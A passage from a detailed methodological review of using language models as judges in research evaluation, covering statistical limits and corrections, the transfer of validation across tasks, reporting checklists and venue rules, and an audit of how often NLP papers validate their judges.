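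Small calibration sets also limit these checks. In the worked example, a drop in specificity from 0.7 to 0.6 was enough to remove the gap. With 100 incorrect answers from each system, the margin of error on the difference in specificity is about 13 percentage points, so the team would often miss a drop of that size. To have an 80% chance of detecting it, they would need about 350 incorrect answers from each system.

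If the error rates depend on something visible, such as answer length, researchers can estimate them separately for short and long answers and then combine the results, but each group needs its own calibration items. Lee and colleagues suggest this approach as future work, and *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) extends its own correction to judges whose performance varies between kinds of output.

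### How many human labels a judge can save

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, show that there is a limit to how far any method of this kind can reduce the need for human labels. Even with unlimited judge calls, n human labels give an estimate at most as precise as n / (1 − ρ²) labels would give without the judge, where ρ is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. In the worked example ρ² is 0.375, so 200 labels with the judge are equivalent to at most 320 without it.

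Their main theorem shows that if a judge is no more accurate at the task than the system it evaluates, ρ² can't exceed one half. The judge can then reduce the number of human labels needed by at most half, however many verdicts it gives.

The limit is so low because a judge can make as many mistakes as the system it grades. If both are right 90% of the time, each makes 10 mistakes in 100 answers. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9, combining its scores with 200 human labels gives an estimate about as precise as 330 human labels would give alone. If both rise to 0.97, the equivalent is about 750 labels, but a judge that good may not exist for the newest systems.

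In experiments on MMLU, an older multiple-choice benchmark, and on MT-Bench, Dorner and colleagues found that using a model as a judge rarely cut the number of labels needed by more than half. It did so only when the best available models judged much weaker ones.

The limit applies less often when the judge has a reference answer, as in Vaugrante and Hagendorff's exam task. Such a judge can be far more accurate than the system it grades, which makes a larger reduction in human labels possible.

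Dorner and colleagues also explain why a high agreement rate does little to rule out bias. A judge that agrees with the truth on 85% of answers could overstate one system's score by 15 points and understate another's by 15, so it could rank two systems in the wrong order even if their true scores were almost 30 points apart. To guarantee the correct order of two systems 2 points apart, the judge would need more than 99% agreement on each.

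The errors can line up in this harmful way when the judge is weaker than the systems. Suppose the questions have two options, the judge uses its own answers as the key, and each system is right wherever the judge is right. Any other question a system gets right is one the judge got wrong, so the judge marks the system's answer as a mistake, and the best system ranks last. Real systems don't fit this pattern perfectly, but when Llama 3 70B, which is 79% accurate on MMLU, supplied the key for ten leading models, it heavily distorted their ranking.

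### Testing whether a judge can replace an annotator

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for whether a judge's labels can replace a human annotator's. Several people label the same modest set of items. The test then leaves out one person at a time and checks whether the judge or that person agrees more closely with the remaining annotators.

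The judge wins against an annotator if, after an allowance for being cheaper than a person, it does at least as well by a statistically significant margin. The test corrects for the number of annotators because each extra comparison adds another chance of a lucky win. By default, the judge passes if it wins against at least half of them, or two out of three in a group of three. Because the number of wins can take only a few values, Calderon and colleagues compare judges by a finer measure, the average probability that the judge does as well as the annotator left out.

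The test sets a realistic standard, since it doesn't require a judge to agree with people more than they agree with each other. But a judge can pass and still give a biased score. Suppose half of the answers are correct and each annotator mislabels 15% of all answers at random. The judge accepts every correct answer and 20% of the incorrect ones, so it errs on only 10% of the answers and would probably pass with enough items. Its raw score would still be 0.60 instead of 0.50, because all its errors raise the score, while an annotator's errors would mostly cancel.

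### Why validation on one task does not transfer

A paper may validate its judge by citing good agreement with humans on some other task. In *LLMs instead of Human Judges?*, Bavaresco, Bernardi and colleagues (2024) tested how well such evidence carries over to new tasks. Their collection, JUDGE-BENCH, has 20 datasets with human labels and over 70,000 items. It is unrelated to JudgeBench, which Norman and colleagues used. Eleven models judged the items, in most cases with the instructions given to the human annotators.

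The table shows selected results. For the translation datasets, the measure is Spearman's correlation, which shows how similarly the judge and the humans rank the items. The last column gives the agreement between one human and the combined human label, where Bavaresco and colleagues could estimate it.

| Dataset | What the judge assesses | Measure | GPT-4o | Mixtral-8x22B | One human |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
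| LLMBar-natural | Following instructions | Kappa | 0.84 | 0.72 | – |
| LLMBar-adversarial | Following instructions, misleading cases | Kappa | 0.58 | 0.20 | – |
| QAGS | Factual consistency of summaries | Kappa | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| CoLa | Grammatical acceptability | Kappa | 0.34 | 0.54 | – |
| Topical Chat | Dialogue quality | Kappa | 0.05 | −0.03 | 0.58 |
| DICES-990 | Safety of conversations | Kappa | −0.24 | −0.16 | 0.27 |
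| WMT 2020 | English–German translation | Correlation | 0.63 | 0.51 | 0.81 |
| WMT 2023 | English–German translation | Correlation | 0.22 | 0.23 | – |

A team that validated GPT-4o on QAGS would have found it nearly as good as a human, but on Topical Chat it did hardly better than chance, although people agreed with each other reasonably well. Even for translations in the same language pair, GPT-4o's correlation with human labels fell from 0.63 on the 2020 dataset to 0.22 on the 2023 one. The best judge also changed between tasks, as Mixtral-8x22B beat GPT-4o on grammatical acceptability but did much worse on the misleading instructions.

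Some of the low scores reflect refusals. When a model gave no valid answer, often on safety questions, Bavaresco and colleagues substituted a random label, which pulls kappa towards zero. Random labels don't explain the negative values for DICES-990, where the judges disagreed with people more often than expected by chance.

All the models tend to agree more with human labels on text that people wrote than on text that models wrote. Testing a judge on human writing may therefore overstate how well it will grade AI systems. On rating scales, the models also agreed more with non-experts than with experts. Bavaresco and colleagues suggest that non-experts and models may both rely on surface features, but they have not tested this.

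The models date from 2024, and newer judges would probably score higher, but the variation between tasks remains. In Fiedler's study, Gemma 4 31B judged the same model with the same instructions on every subject, and its J was 0.64 in maths but 0.18 in biology. Using the maths error rates to correct the biology scores would have given badly wrong results.

Validation on the right task can mislead too, if it uses systems unlike those in the paper. Xu, Gaur and colleagues (2025), in *The Progress Illusion*, point out that researchers usually validate judges on systems that differ much more in capability than the systems developers use judges to compare. The calibration items should therefore come from the systems the paper compares.

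### When the human labellers disagree

The correction treats the human label as correct. Lee and colleagues assume that annotators agree or that a fixed rule settles their disagreements, and they leave a fuller treatment to future work.

How reasonable this is depends on the task. In *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz Junior and colleagues, 2025), three trained experts compared each of 1,994 answers with a reference answer, and the average kappa between experts was 0.80. On the safety conversations in DICES-990, one person's labels had a kappa of only 0.27 with the combined label, so the human label there depends heavily on who did the labelling.

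Correcting a judge's scores with noisy human labels can make them less accurate. Suppose a system answers 80% of questions correctly, the judge makes no mistakes, and human labellers mislabel a random 10% of the answers. The labellers would mark 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74% of the answers correct. Calibration would treat the difference as judge error and lower the judge's accurate score of 0.80 to 0.74.

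The error is larger if the team reuses the calibration set for a second system. Of the answers that the humans labelled incorrect, 31% were really correct, so the perfect judge appears to have a specificity of 0.69. Its apparent sensitivity is 0.97. If the second system is right on 50% of questions, its corrected score is (0.50 + 0.69 − 1) / (0.69 + 0.97 − 1), or about 0.29. The corrected gap between the systems is then 45 points, when the true gap is 30, even though the judge made no mistakes and the human labellers were equally error-prone on both systems.

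Collecting several labels per item reduces the problem. If three labellers each make independent mistakes on 10% of items, their majority is wrong on 2.8%. Publishing how often the labellers agree with each other also helps readers interpret the judge's agreement with them. Han and colleagues found that 27 of 54 judges agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, and four of these did slightly better. They caution that such consistency may mean that a judge is more reliable or that it oversimplifies difficult cases.

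The choice of agreement measure also affects which claims a paper can support. Han and colleagues describe a judge that scores answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its correlation with human scores can be 0.95 while its kappa is only 0.45, because lowering every score by the same amount doesn't change the correlation. A paper that reports only a correlation therefore can't support a claim about a system's absolute score.

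When people disagree because they have different standards, a majority vote does not help, since it records only the more popular view. A team can instead estimate the share of people who would accept each answer. This requires more labels per item and a correction that allows for values between 0 and 1.

A judge may also agree with human annotators simply because similar biases affect both, as Bavaresco and colleagues warn. If both prefer longer answers, the calibration set will show few errors, and the corrected score will still favour the system that writes more.

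## Checklists and venue rules for reporting judges

Readers can tell whether a team used the five safeguards only if the paper reports them. Since 2025, researchers have proposed several checklists and protocols for papers that rely on an LLM judge. Authors can ignore these proposals but must follow the rules of the conference or journal where they publish, and those rules mostly cover other uses of language models.

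### Principles from information retrieval

Researchers in information retrieval, the study of search systems, have long paid people to label which documents are relevant to a query. Some now use LLM judges instead, as Microsoft does for Bing. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (Balog, Metzler and Qin, March 2025) gives guidelines for this practice. It recommends that authors report the judge's version, exact prompts and settings, use several judges, and have people check the results on a representative sample. It also recommends using the same judge with the same settings for every system in a comparison.

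A month later, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, described fourteen recurring problems and ways to measure and guard against each one. They accept judges in research papers under three conditions. Researchers must have recently validated the judge against real users' judgments and used other metrics alongside it. They must show that the judge did not influence the development of the systems it scores. They must also measure and address its likely biases.

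The second condition covers a failure that the five safeguards do not target. Dietz and colleagues ranked the 60 best entries in a 2024 retrieval competition twice, once with human labels and once with a judge called Umbrela. The rankings agreed well, with a tau of 0.84, meaning that about 8% of the pairs of systems were in opposite orders. They then used Umbrela's labels to reorder the documents that each system returned. This improved the systems according to the human labels, so building a judge into a search system can help. But when Umbrela also scored the reordered results, tau fell to 0.63 for all 60 systems and to 0.44 for the top 20. Umbrela gave twelve systems more than 0.95 on a scale where 1 is a perfect ranking, but the same systems scored only 0.68 to 0.72 with the human labels.

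Umbrela worked well on the original systems, so validating it on them would not have revealed this problem. Readers need to know which models the systems use as well as which model judged them.

To counter self-preference, Dietz and colleagues suggest a majority vote among several judges, excluding any judge related to the system being scored. This conflicts with the guideline that all systems should get the same judge. Suppose a panel has a GPT, a Claude and a Gemini judge, and the GPT judge is the strictest. The strictest judge would then score a system built on an unrelated model but not one built on GPT. Authors who use this rule should therefore also publish each judge's verdicts separately.

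Dietz and colleagues also advise organisers of evaluation campaigns to hide the judge's identity and prompt, since developers who know them can tailor their systems to the judge. Under the other proposals, by contrast, authors would disclose both. Organisers can meet both aims by publishing the judge and prompt after submissions close, but they would then need a different judge or prompt for the next round.

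Dietz and colleagues also warn that people who see a model's label before giving their own tend to agree with it, even when it is clearly wrong. They suggest planting false labels to test whether the annotators are paying attention. A paper that reports high agreement between the judge and human labellers should therefore say whether the labellers saw the judge's verdicts first.

### The Minimum Viable Validation Protocol

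The protocol that Norman and colleagues proposed in June 2026 is a set of tests to run before using a judge:

1. Report kappa, or a similar measure that corrects for chance, as the main figure for agreement.
2. Judge every pair in both orders and report the net position bias.
3. Repeat the judgments at least three times at temperature zero, with stored replies switched off.
4. Use at least two benchmarks, one with labels based on preference and one with labels based on correctness.
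5. If test-retest reliability is above 0.95, check that net position bias is below 0.10 before calling the judge reliable.

The fifth step can give odd results, because net position bias hides preferences that cancel out. In Norman and colleagues' own data, Gemini 2.5 Flash fails this step with a net bias of 0.125, and GPT-4o-mini passes with 0.047. Yet swapping the answers changed about 12% of each judge's verdicts on MT-Bench, and on JudgeBench it changed 21.9% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's verdicts and 38.0% of GPT-4o-mini's. A limit on the share of changed verdicts would have been more sensible. A team would probably still have got a warning about GPT-4o-mini from the fourth step, since the judge's kappa on JudgeBench was only 0.325.

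Running MT-Bench and JudgeBench three times in both orders takes about 16,400 judge calls. None of those calls uses the paper's own data, so a team can complete the whole protocol without comparing the judge with a human on the paper's task.

The protocol doesn't require confidence intervals either. Norman and colleagues give none for their agreement figures because they scored every item in each benchmark and regard the results as complete counts. That is reasonable for describing those items, but a prediction of how GPT-5.4 will behave on similar questions rests on only 350 JudgeBench pairs. For that prediction, the share of verdicts that changed, 10.5%, has a margin of error of about 3 percentage points.

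### Validation in each language

*Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings* (Doğruöz et al., 2026) followed in July with advice based on its own audit of multilingual papers. Its first recommendation is to validate the judge in every language where a paper uses it. It gives the example of a team that translated MT-Bench into Arabic and relied on the judge's reliability in English without retesting it in Arabic.

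They also ask for human evaluation of at least a small subset, with estimates of statistical confidence. Authors should describe how they chose the human evaluators, how well the evaluators know the language and the subject, and which population they represent. Someone who speaks the standard form of a language may misjudge a text in a dialect.

Their third recommendation, stricter than anything in the other proposals, is that researchers should use an LLM judge only if no existing metric works as well or better, and should report validated metrics beside it where they can. A simple metric such as chrF, which compares short strings of characters with a reference text, can catch an answer in the wrong variety of a language. The fourth recommendation is to test cultural knowledge and specialist fields separately, because a judge may be fluent in a language but miss what a response means to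 people who speak the language.

The advice on human labels is especially important for languages that few models handle well. In those languages, the same model may have to both write and judge the answers, so researchers may be unable to repeat the comparison with a competent judge from another developer.

### LLJ Cards

*LLJ Cards*, which Chehbouni and colleagues published in September 2026, is the longest of these proposals. It has 45 questions on five cards:

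- Context (9 questions): the application, the items to judge, the audience, and the background of the researchers
- Evaluation criteria (9): what the team wants to measure, how it chose and validated its criteria, and what they miss
- Prototyping (9): the pilot study, including which models and prompts the team tried
- Pipeline (10): the final judge, its prompt, its cost, and how its output becomes a score
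- Evaluation (8): how the team validated the scores, and what harm wrong results could cause

The order comes from measurement theory in the social sciences, where researchers define a concept before choosing an instrument to measure it. One question is whether the team should evaluate the concept at all. Chehbouni and colleagues mention studies in which researchers give language models psychological tests designed for people, without first working out what the results would mean for a model.

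A team may try six judges and keep the one that favours its system, and a description of the final judge wouldn't reveal this. The prototyping card is meant to record all the models, prompts and settings the team tested, the results of that stage, and why the team stopped. A team that completes the card fully would have to disclose the other five judges' results.

### The proposals compared

| Safeguard | Dietz and colleagues | Norman and colleagues | Doğruöz and colleagues | *LLJ Cards* |
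|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact version | Only as part of a test for self-preference | Not required | Not in the four recommendations | Yes, with the date of access |
| Full prompt | Hidden in evaluation campaigns | Not required | Not in the four recommendations | Yes |
| Both answer orders | Not covered | Yes | Not in the four recommendations | Only a general question about reliability |
| Judge from a second family | Yes, in a majority vote | Not required | Not in the four recommendations | Asks whether the team used a panel |
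| Human labels on the paper's own task | Yes, and recent ones | No, two existing benchmarks | Yes, in each language | Asks how the team validated the judge |
| Confidence intervals | Not covered | Not required | Yes | "Statistical analysis if appropriate" |

The column for Doğruöz and colleagues refers to their four main recommendations. They also provide a separate checklist for authors and reviewers in an appendix.

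None of the columns covers all six rows. The protocol and *LLJ Cards* complement each other because the protocol requires tests and *LLJ Cards* specifies the details needed to interpret those tests. But a team could follow both and still publish a conclusion that depends on one judge, with no interval around the result.

### A completed card

Suppose a team at a bank is comparing two systems for summarising customer complaints. System A uses GPT-5.4-mini and system B uses Claude Haiku 4.5. The judge, GPT-5.4, compares their summaries of 400 complaints and picks A's for 224, or 56%. The table gives the team's answers to the *LLJ Cards* questions on the model, the prompt, the score and the evaluation.

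| Question | The team's answer | What a reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Model | GPT-5.4, accessed 8 June 2026, temperature 0, reasoning off; chosen because earlier papers used it | The judge and system A come from the same developer |
| Reproducibility | Proprietary; no open-source alternative; code public | Nobody can rerun the judge after OpenAI withdraws it |
| Budget | $1.20 | The team could easily have afforded more tests |
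| Prompt | Full text; asks for the "more useful" summary, A or B, without defining "useful" | The judge had to choose a winner even when the summaries were equally good |
| Final score | Share of complaints on which A wins | The team didn't weight complaints by importance |
| How the judge was validated | Kappa of 0.60 with two editors on 150 news summaries | Nobody has compared the judge with people on complaints |
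| Results by subgroup | A wins 64% of the 200 long complaints and 48% of the 200 short ones | A's lead comes entirely from long complaints |
| Validity of the scores | Not tested beyond the news summaries | A higher score may not mean that staff find the summary more useful |
| Limitations | English only | The team overlooked the limitations visible in the rows above |
| Maintenance | None planned; a single study | The result may not hold for later versions of the systems |

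The card gives readers far more information than the sentence "we used GPT-5.4 as a judge." It would lead a careful reader to doubt that A is better, even though the 95% interval for A's win rate, about 51% to 61%, is above 50%.

But it omits the order of the summaries, because none of the questions covers it. Suppose A's summary always came first. In Norman and colleagues' tests, swapping the answers changed 11.4% of GPT-5.4's verdicts on MT-Bench, which would be about 46 of the 400 complaints. If the judge chose whichever summary came first on all 46, A would have 178 wins that held in both orders and B would have 176, so the systems would be nearly level. This is the worst case, since some of the changes might favour the second summary. The team could have checked for this by running the judge again with the order swapped, for another $1.20.

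### Rules that bind authors

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submission. In 2025 it added an item on whether the paper describes its use of language models, if they are an important, original or non-standard part of the core methods. Authors don't have to declare help with writing, editing or formatting. The item doesn't mention judges. A team whose main result comes from a judge should probably describe the judge under this rule, though it could argue that its core method is the system it built and that the judge is only part of the evaluation.

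In another checklist item, NeurIPS asks for error bars or other information about statistical significance, and for an explanation of what variation they cover. A team could satisfy this item with an interval that accounts for the choice of questions but not the choice of judge. NeurIPS rejects submissions without the checklist and asks reviewers to consider the answers. Authors may answer "no" if they give a reason.

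Authors who submit to the main language-processing conferences fill in the Responsible NLP Research checklist of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL). The 2025 version had items on the use of AI assistants in research, coding or writing, on experimental settings, and on descriptive statistics. The checklist has an item for the full text of the instructions given to people who label data, but no matching item for the prompt of a judge that does the same work. Reviewers can read the checklist answers, but they would need the judge's prompts and raw verdicts to verify claims about the judge.

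Norman and colleagues' paper shows how differently authors may treat AI writing assistance and language-model judges. Its statement on AI assistance covers copy-editing, formatting and similar tasks, and rules out any use in data collection, although the data consist of about 541,000 verdicts from language models. The paper describes those judges in detail elsewhere, but a paper that described its judge badly could include the same statement. Norman and colleagues' notes for a responsibility checklist also explain why they report single values without confidence intervals. That explanation is useful to readers, but the checklist did not lead them to calculate the intervals.

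The rules for the 2026 edition of ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models. Authors were also asked to describe the model's role if it contributed significantly to the research ideas or the writing. These rules, like those of NeurIPS and ACL, had no separate item on judges.

Medical journals have required checklists for longer. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (McKinney, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that many journals now require authors to follow a reporting guideline. One guideline, TRIPOD-LLM, has items for different kinds of medical studies of language models and emphasises transparency and performance on the specific task. Radiology has its own guideline, FLAIR.

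McKinney and colleagues also say that authors who use models to help carry out an evaluation, including as judges, should publish the prompts. They add that authors can have several models do the same task while people review a sample of the results. The primer includes a figure made with ChatGPT, and the caption gives the model, the settings and the date of access. Readers need the same details about a judge, because its output affects a paper's conclusions much more than an illustration does.

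### Whether checklists change practice

Chehbouni and colleagues argue that most work on judges has produced technical fixes, such as better prompts and bias corrections, and neglected the lack of standard, transparent evaluation practices. They think judges have made evaluation so easy that researchers skip the work of defining and validating what they measure. On this view, a form that slows researchers down is useful because it restores what Chehbouni and colleagues call "good friction".

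Some of the failures in earlier sections support checklists and venue rules. Better records, unlike a more accurate judge, would have saved Yang and colleagues' debate experiment and revealed the changed prompt behind Chen and colleagues' misleading kappa.

Other failures can be found only by testing the judge. Readers could not have learned from any description of Mistral Large or its prompt how often this judge rejected Gemma 3's correct biology answers in Fiedler's study. Documentation can show that a team did not run the necessary test, but not what the result would have been. The disagreement therefore matters most when a team has little time and must choose between answering more checklist questions and labelling more answers.

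At ten minutes a question, the form's 45 questions take seven and a half hours. Chehbouni and colleagues limit the work by asking for the full pipeline and evaluation cards only for the final judge, and by concentrating the heaviest testing on a small sample. Some questions matter much more than others for deciding whether a conclusion depends on the judge. For example, the researchers' nationality or class may influence how they define harmful speech, but it is unlikely to affect whether a judge can mark arithmetic.

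Long forms also encourage box-ticking. *LLJ Cards* asks whether the team has tested its judge for reliability. A team using Qwen 3 8B as its judge could truthfully answer yes after repeating its runs, even though that judge has a severe position bias. Norman and colleagues warn that a team could adopt only part of their protocol, such as reporting kappa without swapping the order of the answers, and wrongly believe it had dealt with the judge's reliability.

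Requests for specific numbers are harder to satisfy with an empty answer. To answer "What share of verdicts changed when you swapped the answers?", a team must run the test or admit that it did not. Fiedler's request for the judge's sensitivity and specificity on each system works the same way. Authors may then choose the benchmark on which the number looks best, so the form must also require them to state which data they used.

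There is some evidence that mandatory checklists change what authors report. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 responses to an earlier checklist at language-processing conferences. Papers reported more about their settings and summary statistics after the conferences introduced it, though other changes in the field over the same period may have contributed. Submissions with more "yes" answers were also more likely to be accepted. This may mean that careful papers are better, but it also gives authors a reason to answer "yes" too readily.

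There is much less evidence on the newer proposals. *LLJ Cards* is a month old, and Chehbouni and colleagues report no trial with researchers who had not helped to design it. Dietz and colleagues describe two companies that use some of their guardrails. One, the coaching company Valence, found that its judge rated its system higher than human assessors did, so it now uses different models to write and to score responses and calibrates the scores on human labels. This shows that a company can apply the guardrails, but not that the published principles persuaded anyone to adopt them. There appears to be no count of how many papers follow any of these proposals.

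## An audit of human validation in 14,171 language-processing papers

In *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) used language models to read a large number of papers and find out how often authors validate their judges. (This is a different team from the Yang and colleagues of the debate experiment.) NLG stands for natural language generation, the branch of language processing in which systems write text, such as summaries, translations or replies in a conversation. The paper first came out in January 2026 as *Order in the Evaluation Court*. Yang and colleagues revised and retitled it in May, and it is in the October proceedings of EMNLP, a major language-processing conference.

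### How the audit worked

The 14,171 papers appeared between 2020 and 2025 in the main programmes of four conferences: ACL, EMNLP, NAACL and the much smaller INLG, which specialises in text generation. After software converted each PDF to plain text, three language models from different developers (DeepSeek-R1, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-235B) answered four yes-or-no questions about every paper: whether it deals with text generation, uses automatic metrics, uses an LLM judge, and has people evaluate the outputs. The three models also listed details such as the names of the judge models and the criteria the judges scored.

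A majority vote left 8,665 text-generation papers. A fourth model, DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus, checked the answers against the full text and corrected them, which reduced the number to 8,019. The researchers then excluded 15 tasks they didn't consider open-ended writing, including code generation, mathematics and instruction following, and kept the 30 most common of the remaining tasks. That left 3,334 papers. The model calls cost about $50 in total.

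The last filter removed most of the papers that use judges. According to the corrected answers, about 1,980 of the 14,171 papers (14.0%) used a judge, but only 679 of those are among the 3,334 that remained. The audit's validation figures therefore cover about a third of the judge-using papers it found. A notable omission is instruction following, where researchers often use judges to compare chatbots in pairs, as in MT-Bench. Papers on the excluded tasks may validate their judges more or less often than the rest.

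Yang and colleagues checked for validation in a separate step. They had DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus reread the 433 papers that used both a judge and human evaluation and label whether each one explicitly compared the two on the same outputs. A "yes" means only that the paper made the comparison, so a paper that reported a correlation of 0.2 on 20 outputs counts the same as one that reported 0.8 on 2,000.

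### The growth of judge use

Language-model judges appeared in less than 1% of the 3,334 papers from before 2023 and in 46% of those from 2025. Over the six years, the share of papers with human evaluation fell from 51% to 43%, so by 2025 judges were more common than human raters. Few authors used judges instead of the older automatic metrics, which appeared in around 95% of papers throughout.

The use of judges grew unevenly across tasks. In dialogue generation, more than 40% of papers used a judge in 2025. In question answering, 137 of 462 papers used one over the whole period. Machine translation has well-established metrics, and the January version found only 31 translation papers with a judge, most of them from 2025.

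Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, searched 24,291 text-generation papers for phrases such as "GPT-4 evaluates" and found 19 that used a language-model judge in 2023, 109 in 2024 and 224 in 2025. Their other figures suggest that 224 is between 12% and 15% of their papers from 2025, far below the audit's 46%. They describe their counts as a conservative lower bound because the search misses papers that word the idea differently. Also, more than half of their papers are about machine translation, where judges are rare. Both studies show a steep rise in judge use, but the share depends heavily on the method and the sample.

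### Which denominator answers which question

DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus classified 254 papers as containing an explicit comparison with human verdicts. That is 59% or 8%, depending on the denominator.

| Papers in the denominator | Number | Share that validated the judge | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used both a judge and human evaluation | 433 | 58.7% | When a team has human verdicts, does it compare the judge with them? |
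| Used a judge | 679 | 37.4% | How likely is a paper with a judge to have validated it? |
| All the papers analysed | 3,334 | 7.6% | How common are papers with a validated judge? |

The abstract gives only the last figure, as "fewer than 8% of papers". A reader could easily take this to mean that more than 92% of papers with a judge failed to validate it, when the correct figure is about 63%. Most of the 3,334 papers did not use a judge, and many were published before the method existed.

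The middle row is the relevant one for deciding how far to trust a paper that uses a judge. Of the 679 papers, 254 compared the judge with people, 179 used both but never compared them, and 246 had no human evaluation. Both versions of the paper report that the 433 papers with both kinds of evaluation make up 12.3% of the total, but the correct figure is 13.0%.

In 2025, 16% of all papers validated a judge, about twice the six-year average of 7.6%. The figure rose because a larger share of papers used a judge. That year 46% of papers used one, and about 35% of those validated it, slightly below the 37.4% for the whole period.

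The 179 papers that had both human and judge verdicts but didn't compare them are the easiest to improve. In 76.3% of them, people and the judge scored at least one criterion in common. (This percentage probably leaves out a few papers, since no whole number out of 179 gives exactly 76.3%.) Yang and colleagues conclude that a comparison was generally feasible. If all of these papers had compared the verdicts, the share of judge-using papers with validation would have risen from 37% to about 58%. However, some teams would have needed new labels, because people and the judge can score the same criterion on different outputs.

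The share of papers counted as validating their judge also depends on how validation is defined. Schmidtová and colleagues found that 61.4% of papers with a judge also reported human evaluation, close to the 64% in the other audit. But 86.2% of those papers mentioned validation or manual checking, or 53% of all papers with a judge, compared with 37% in the other audit. A team that read some of the judge's verdicts and found them sensible could count as validating under this definition, but not under a definition that requires an explicit comparison with human verdicts.

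Two features of the audit's design bias the 37.4% in opposite directions. The audit looked for validation only in papers with their own human evaluation, so it may have missed teams that tested their judge on human labels published by others. It also doesn't separate papers that use a judge to compare systems from papers about the judge itself. Researchers who propose a new judge normally have to compare it with people, so including their papers probably makes ordinary practice look better than it is.

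### Testing the audit by its own standard

The audit itself used language models to label documents, so the safeguards against judge-dependent conclusions apply to it too. Yang and colleagues name all four models, print the three main prompts in full and report the temperature as 1. Their description of the setup doesn't give the dates of the model calls, and they report no repeated runs, although answers can vary between runs at that temperature.

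Using three models was important because their individual results differed. Before the vote, GPT-OSS-120B identified a language-model judge in 15.4% of the 14,171 papers, and Qwen3-235B identified one in 18.7%. For human evaluation, the figures were 26.7% and 34.4%, respectively. An audit using only one of these models could therefore have reported almost a third more human evaluation than an audit using the other.

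The researchers also compared the models' final labels with human labels on 110 papers. Two people read each paper, and a third settled any disagreements. The models' labels matched the human ones 95.5% of the time on whether a paper used a judge, and 90.0% of the time on whether it had human evaluation. The first two readers agreed with each other about judge use 89.1% of the time. The published precision and recall imply that all the models' errors were false positives, with five papers wrongly labelled as using a judge and 11 as having human evaluation.

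Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction with these error rates lowers the 2025 share of papers with a judge from 46% to about 43%, and the share with human evaluation from 43% to about a third, so judges remain ahead. Both corrections are probably too large. Most of the false positives for human evaluation were in papers that the readers did not consider text generation, and the later task filter removed many such papers.

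The count of 254 is less certain because it depends on a single model. To check it, nine researchers read 90 of the 433 papers, with two readers per paper. DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus had found a comparison in 72 of the 90, and it agreed with the combined human labels on 88.9% of the papers (kappa 0.67). These figures imply that the researchers confirmed 66 of the model's 72 positive answers and found a comparison in four of the 18 papers where the model had found none.

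If the 90 papers are typical of the 433, the true number of validating papers is about 273 rather than 254:

254 × 66/72 + 179 × 4/18 ≈ 233 + 40 = 273

That is 40% of the papers with a judge. The 95% interval is roughly 35% to 46%, and it is this wide mostly because only 18 negative answers were checked. The finding that fewer than half of these papers validated their judge therefore holds after accounting for the model's mistakes.

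Disagreement among the human readers is harder to allow for. They gave the same answer on only 75.6% of the papers (kappa 0.45), which is lower than the model's agreement with the combined human label. Yang and colleagues combined the human results by keeping every comparison that either reader recorded, which produced 70 papers with validation. The agreement rate implies that both readers found validation in only about 48. If validation counted only when both readers found it, the audit would have overstated how many papers validate their judge. The low agreement suggests that papers often describe validation too vaguely for two specialists to recognise it.

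All the human readers were co-authors of the audit or students paid by their institutions. For the 110-paper check, the guidelines also told them that the models had classified every paper as text generation. Dietz and colleagues warned that people who label data tend to agree with a model's answer when they know it. That tendency may have inflated agreement on the first question, though the readers still overruled the models on many papers.

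### Agreement on overall quality, fluency and coherence

When authors do compare their judge with people, agreement depends on what the judge scores. In the papers that the researchers read themselves, the median correlation with human ratings was moderately high for overall quality. It was near or below 0.4 for fluency and coherence, with wide variation between papers. Judges also matched people poorly on how useful a text was for its task.

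The January version reported a similar pattern from numbers the model had extracted. Average correlations were 0.47 to 0.71 for overall quality (depending on the measure), 0.35 to 0.54 for coherence, and 0.35 for fluency. But the model had missed most of the evidence. In the papers with validation, it found an average of 4.31 separate results, whereas people found 13.86. Converting the PDFs to text had lost most of the tables, where authors usually report results for single criteria. The model could still find averages for overall quality because authors also mention them in the running text.

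This made the extracted sample lopsided. Overall quality accounted for 26.3% of the results that the model found but only 5.9% of those that people found. The extracted values were mostly accurate, with 91% within 0.05 of the human reading, so checking only those values would not have revealed the gap. For the revised version, the researchers used the model only to decide whether a paper had validated its judge, and took the correlations from 70 papers that people had read. Some of the four comparisons that the model overlooked may also have been in lost tables.

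Correlations on fluency can be low even when a judge is excellent at recognising fluent text. If nearly every summary in a study is fluent, people will rate them all 4 or 5 out of 5, and the differences will mostly reflect the raters' moods and habits. Overall quality varies more, and combining several aspects into one score may cancel some of the noise. The correlations for different criteria also come from different sets of papers, so part of the gap may reflect easier data or better judges in the papers that measured overall quality.

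The pattern still matters because authors mostly use judges for other criteria. Judges scored correctness in 480 of the audited papers, factual truth in 465 and coherence in 279. Overall quality ranked eighth, with 223 papers, and fluency wasn't in the top ten. Good agreement on overall quality therefore does little to support most of the scores that papers report.

Yang and colleagues respond with a checklist of six questions. Two cover the choice of automatic metrics, two cover whether each metric has a named quality to measure and is suited to it, and the last two cover judges. Authors should report how well their judge correlates with human labels on a public benchmark that covers the criterion, or label a sample of outputs themselves if none exists. They should also use human experts for sensitive criteria and for those on which judges agree poorly with people.

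Asking for validation on each criterion is clearly better than asking for a single agreement figure. The option of using a public benchmark is weaker because a judge's agreement with people can differ widely between datasets for the same task, as Bavaresco and colleagues found. A good benchmark result may therefore not hold for a paper's own outputs.

### Whether judges are replacing human evaluation

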